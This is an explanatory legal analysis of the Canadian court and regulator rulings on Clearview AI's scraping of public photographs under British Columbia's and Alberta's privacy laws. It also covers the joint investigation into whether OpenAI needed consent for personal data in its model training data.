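When deciding whether to hear a case, the Supreme Court of Canada mainly looks for questions of public importance. Whether a web crawler alone can connect a foreign company to a province seems to be such a question, since Google dropped its challenge to jurisdiction before *Equustek* reached the court. It is not clear how much of the application concerns that question, because the court posts the parties' written arguments online only after it grants leave. If the court refuses leave, the 2026 ruling will stand, but the refusal will not mean that the court agrees with the ruling's reasoning.

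## Why did photographs open to anyone online still need consent?

Clearview argued that it copied only what anyone could see. PIPA lets organisations use public information without consent only if it comes from a source listed in the regulations, and the Commissioner decided that social media sites were not on the list. He also decided that a reasonable person would not consider Clearview's purpose appropriate, so the company would have been in breach even if he had been wrong about the list.

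### The meaning of "publication"

The relevant part of the list covers personal details found in any "printed or electronic publication that is available to the public". The regulation gives "a magazine, book or newspaper" as examples, whether on paper or online. A public Instagram page is electronic and available to the public, so the dispute was over whether it is a "publication".

Clearview told the regulators that the definition of "publicly available" "could hardly be broader" and included public blogs, public social media and any other public website. It cited *Lukács v. Canada*, in which the Federal Court of Appeal read the term to cover anything open to citizens at large. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners replied that *Lukács* concerned the privacy statute for federal government bodies, which does not define the term by a list of sources.

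The regulators started from the principle that privacy statutes are quasi-constitutional, so courts interpret the rights in them broadly and the exceptions narrowly. They also thought that social media differs from a magazine because its content changes constantly and people keep some control over it. Someone can later delete a photograph or make the account private. If every public page were a publication, the exception would cover the entire open web.

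The British Columbia courts only had to decide whether this reading was reasonable, and both found that it was. Iyer also relied on the principle that when a rule gives a few examples, courts normally extend it only to things of the same kind. Facebook differs from the rule's examples of magazines, books and newspapers because users, rather than authors, create most of its content. Iyer did not think it mattered that newspapers also post on social media or let readers comment on their websites.

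This distinction works well for Facebook but less well for a personal blog or a company's staff page, where readers contribute nothing. The regulators excluded those too, but Iyer's reasoning is about social media. The Joint Report's point about control fits blogs better because a blogger can take a picture down. However, a newspaper can also change its website.

Clearview also argued that people who post publicly choose to give up their privacy. According to Scassa, in *Clearview AI and Compliance with Canadian Privacy Laws*, Justice Shergill answered by citing *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), where the Supreme Court of Canada said that people can reveal something for a limited purpose and still reasonably expect privacy. Someone who posts a holiday picture accepts that strangers may see it, but has not obviously agreed to let a company measure her face.

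### A newspaper, Instagram and the phone book

Suppose a Vancouver newspaper photographs a man at a charity run and puts the picture on its public website. The exemption covers the picture, so an organisation with a reasonable purpose may copy it without his consent. This is true even if he did not give the newspaper the picture, although the federal and Alberta exemptions have a condition of that kind. It is less clear that the exemption covers a vector made from the picture. The Joint Report treated making a vector as a separate collection and use of personal information, and a vector does not "appear in" the newspaper. Clearview would therefore probably have needed his consent to make one.

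If the man posts the same picture on a public Instagram account, the exemption does not apply and Clearview needs his consent to copy it. The same is true if a friend posts it, in which case the man may not know it is online.

A person's telephone directory entry is exempt if the directory is available to the public and the person was allowed to refuse to be listed. A phone book contains no faces, so this exemption would not have helped Clearview directly. But it raises the awkward question of why a chance to opt out is enough for the phone book and not for Instagram, where users can also refuse by making their accounts private.

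One reason is that the regulation lists directories but not social media. Another is that people who stay in the phone book know strangers will use it to look up their numbers, because that is all it is for, whereas Instagram's privacy settings never offered users a choice about facial recognition.

### A right and a need

Clearview also argued that exceptions to consent should not be read narrowly. It said that section 2 of PIPA created a "dual rights" regime because it recognised both the individual's right and the organisation's need, which would leave no reason to favour the individual when interpreting an exception.

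Iyer noted that Clearview had cited no authority for this argument, and held that the Act balances individuals' right to protect their personal information against organizations' need to collect, use or disclose it. The Federal Court of Appeal had said the same of similar wording in the federal statute in *Canada (Privacy Commissioner) v. Facebook, Inc.* (2024). Facebook has appealed that decision to the Supreme Court of Canada.

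The Facebook case is about an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". Only 272 Canadians installed it, but Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000, according to CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest technology law clinic. The Supreme Court of Canada heard the appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment. Its docket showed no ruling by 23 April, but lawyers were by then signing undertakings for a "lock-up", in which they can read a judgment just before its release, so a ruling may have followed fairly soon.

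According to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, the two main issues are what counts as meaningful consent and how closely a company must monitor outsiders who receive its data. The judges could decide both without saying much about rights and needs. If they rejected the Federal Court of Appeal's view of the balance between rights and needs, Iyer's answer would be weaker, but section 2 would still use the word "right" only for individuals.

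### The reasonable purpose test

PIPA's reasonable purpose test applies whether or not an organisation needs consent. The regulators went further and said that even consent could not have made Clearview's purposes appropriate. They took these factors from earlier cases:

- how sensitive the information is;
- whether the organisation has a legitimate need or a genuine business interest;
- whether collecting the information would be effective in meeting that need;
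- whether a less invasive method would work as well at a similar cost;
- whether the loss of privacy is proportional to the benefits.

Clearview complained that the British Columbia cases behind this list were all about employees. Iyer did not think that made them irrelevant.

The regulators considered facial data extremely sensitive because a face identifies a person and changes little over time. Clearview had also collected billions of faces indiscriminately, including children's.

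Iyer summarised four reasons for their conclusion. Clearview's purposes had nothing to do with why people had posted the pictures, such as keeping up with friends. It took the pictures without the knowledge of the websites' operators, some of whom later complained. Its use of them could harm the people shown, through embarrassment, investigation or prosecution. Finally, it exposed people to the risk of misidentification and data breaches, though the vast majority of them would never be involved in a crime. Clearview had itself announced two breaches in 2020, one of its client list and one of its source code.

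Clearview argued in its defence that it helps police solve crimes, and cited successes in cases of murder, armed robbery, child sexual exploitation and terrorism. It said people's reasons for posting their pictures did not matter as long as its own purpose was legitimate. It also denied responsibility for what the police did with a match, comparing itself to a witness who picks someone out of a line-up.

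The regulators accepted that facial recognition can help police investigate serious crimes. But police collect information under public-sector laws and within constitutional limits, and Clearview is a private company without that authority. The regulators found that its "real purpose" was to make a profit, not to enforce the law. Iyer agreed, noting that Clearview had distanced itself from law enforcement by disclaiming responsibility for prosecutions.

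This finding is not enough on its own, because Iyer also said that commercial purposes are not automatically unreasonable. A company that sells DNA tests to the police also does so for profit. The harder question is whether the benefit to the police justifies collecting everyone's face, and the Joint Report's analysis of this is rather thin. The regulators did not work through the factors one by one or ask whether a smaller database, such as one of police mugshots, would do nearly as well. Their case depends mostly on scale, since Clearview collects the faces of millions of people who are not suspected of anything to find a few suspects.

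Clearview offered little evidence in reply. It called the risks speculative, but its own claim that British Columbians "likely form a miniscule proportion" of its database was also a guess.

### Freedom of expression in British Columbia

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, protects freedom of expression. Clearview argued that restricting access to public information infringes this freedom, and that the Commissioner should therefore have read "publication" broadly.

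Iyer answered that courts and regulators may use the Charter to interpret a provision only if it is ambiguous. The Commissioner had not dealt with the Charter argument in his decision, but Iyer agreed with Justice Shergill that the Commissioner's reasons and the record showed he thought the text was clear.

A statute is ambiguous in this sense only if competing readings fit it about equally well, so a disagreement about a word is not enough. Still, the answer is a little convenient, given how much the regulators had to explain. Scassa reports that Justice Shergill thought the Commissioner could have addressed the argument more directly, but also found it hard to see how having to get consent to collect people's information infringed Clearview's freedom of expression.

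In British Columbia, Clearview used the Charter only to argue for a broader reading, but in Alberta it also asked the court to declare parts of that province's law unconstitutional.

### The Alberta ruling

The exemption under Alberta's PIPA covered information in "a publication, including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", but only if it was reasonable to assume that the person it was about had provided it. In May 2025 Justice Feasby found that the Alberta commissioner had reasonably read the exemption to exclude social media. He then asked whether the exemption, read that way, was constitutional.

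He accepted that copying images with a bot can be protected expression when it is part of a process that conveys meaning, as Clearview's search results do. Under *R. v. Oakes* (1986), a government can still justify limiting expression if the limit

1. serves a pressing and substantial aim;
2. is rationally connected to that aim;
3. impairs the freedom no more than necessary;
4. does more good than harm.

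Clearview conceded the first two points. Alberta failed on the other two, mainly because of how the law affected Google. In the passages reproduced by Sookman (2025), Feasby explained that the exemption depended on where information came from, regardless of how it was used. Google would therefore need the consent of every person whose picture it indexed, just as Clearview would. The Alberta commissioner replied that website owners can opt out of Google's index, but Feasby said this did not remove the need for consent. He thought people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find their posts, and sometimes want them to.

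The judge struck out the words "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. "Publication" now has its ordinary meaning, which he took to be "something that has been intentionally made public". That includes pictures posted without privacy settings. The exemption still has a condition about who provided the information, so it may not cover a picture posted by someone other than the person in it.

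Accounts of the ruling differ on how much of the law the court found unconstitutional. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Alberta court finds sections of privacy law unconstitutional* lists sections 12, 17 and 20 of the Act as unconstitutional. Clearview had asked for a declaration about those sections, but Feasby removed words only from the regulation.

The Alberta order survived in full. Feasby described the legislation as using both "a belt and suspenders", and Clearview had weakened only one of the two protections. He upheld the finding that the company's purpose was unreasonable, dismissed its challenge to the order and gave it 50 days to report on its progress. He also said the finding about Clearview's purpose would not apply to other organisations.

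The *Judicial Reviews* page of Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner lists an appeal for 9 October 2026. There was no sign of a judgment by early December.

Feasby's ruling does not bind British Columbia's courts, but they could use his reasoning. Scassa attributes the different outcome in Alberta to a slight difference in wording between the regulations. That difference seems to explain little, because Feasby's main objection was that a list of sources restricts search engines whatever their purpose, and British Columbia's list does the same. Mondaq's *Alberta privacy law unconstitutional* describes the ruling as strong support for a similar challenge to the federal exemption.

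Iyer cited Feasby's judgment on other points but did not discuss its constitutional ruling. Both judges relied on a 2013 Supreme Court of Canada case about a union that had filmed people crossing its picket line, Iyer to show the importance of privacy and Feasby to show that a privacy law can restrict expression too much.

If a court struck the examples from British Columbia's exemption, the exemption could become broader than Alberta's. British Columbia has no condition about who provided the information, so photographs that other people had posted might also be exempt.

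### Search engines

Feasby's worry about Google is a problem for the narrow reading, because if a public Instagram page is not a publication, Google also seems to need consent to index a picture of someone in British Columbia.

PIPA recognises implicit consent only where the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the individual voluntarily gives the organisation the information for that purpose. People who post pictures on Instagram give them to Instagram, not to Google, so implicit consent does not clearly cover indexing by a search engine. Neither the Joint Report nor the 2026 judgment resolves whether it does. The regulators could choose not to act against search engines, but that would not make indexing lawful.

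Sookman, a technology lawyer who also represents Facebook in its Supreme Court appeal, reads the Alberta ruling as letting search engines use public information "without restrictions". That reading goes too far, because search engines would still need a reasonable purpose. In a separate dispute, the federal privacy commissioner asked the Federal Court in August 2026 to order Google to remove specific search results, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* (2026).

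### Training AI models

Companies that build AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT also copy huge amounts of public web material. Sookman argues that the Alberta ruling strongly suggests they can train on public personal information without consent if their purpose is reasonable.

Scassa thinks Feasby might well agree, and she considers it impractical to require consent from everyone whose information is on the web. But she points out that much of the online information about people comes from others, including party photographs, gossip and accusations. She would prefer an exception for "legitimate interests" like the European Union's, combined with duties such as assessing privacy risks. Canadian law has no comparable safeguards for this kind of mass collection.

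The four regulators gave their own answer in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early models behind ChatGPT. They found that OpenAI, unlike Clearview, had an appropriate purpose, because developing a chatbot met a legitimate need. But they also found that it had collected far too much personal information. For example, it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children.

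OpenAI said it had people's implied consent and cited Feasby's remarks about search engines. The regulators replied that people who post publicly may expect less privacy but still expect some. People were also familiar with search engines when OpenAI trained these models, but not with ChatGPT. Some of the posts were years or even decades old, so the people who wrote them could not have foreseen this use.

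OpenAI had not claimed the publicly available exemption for scraped data, and the regulators said it would not have applied anyway. For Alberta, they relied on the condition Feasby had left in place, since indiscriminate scraping would probably pick up information that other people had posted. OpenAI suggested the exemption might cover some of the data it licensed from news organisations and others, but licensed data made up less than 1% of its training data.

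The regulators then disagreed about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI had introduced a filter to mask private individuals' details before training. In its tests, the filter caught 98–99% of the personal information and wrongly flagged 3–6% of the other text. The federal commissioner decided that OpenAI could rely on implied consent, given this filter, other safeguards and the public's greater familiarity with AI by then. He declared the complaint "conditionally resolved".

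The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners could not do the same, because their statutes specify when consent can be implied, and better safeguards or changing public expectations are not enough to imply it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists the complaint as unresolved in both provinces, and Quebec's regulator also considered the consent issue unresolved. British Columbia and Alberta did not decide whether OpenAI's later models comply.

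The meaning of "publication" therefore matters more to AI developers than it did to Clearview, which would have lost anyway because its purpose was unacceptable. A developer with an acceptable purpose could still break British Columbia's PIPA by scraping social media without consent. The act allows consent by notice if people have a reasonable chance to decline and the use is reasonable given how sensitive the information is. But OpenAI told the regulators that it could not identify or locate the people in its raw data to notify them.
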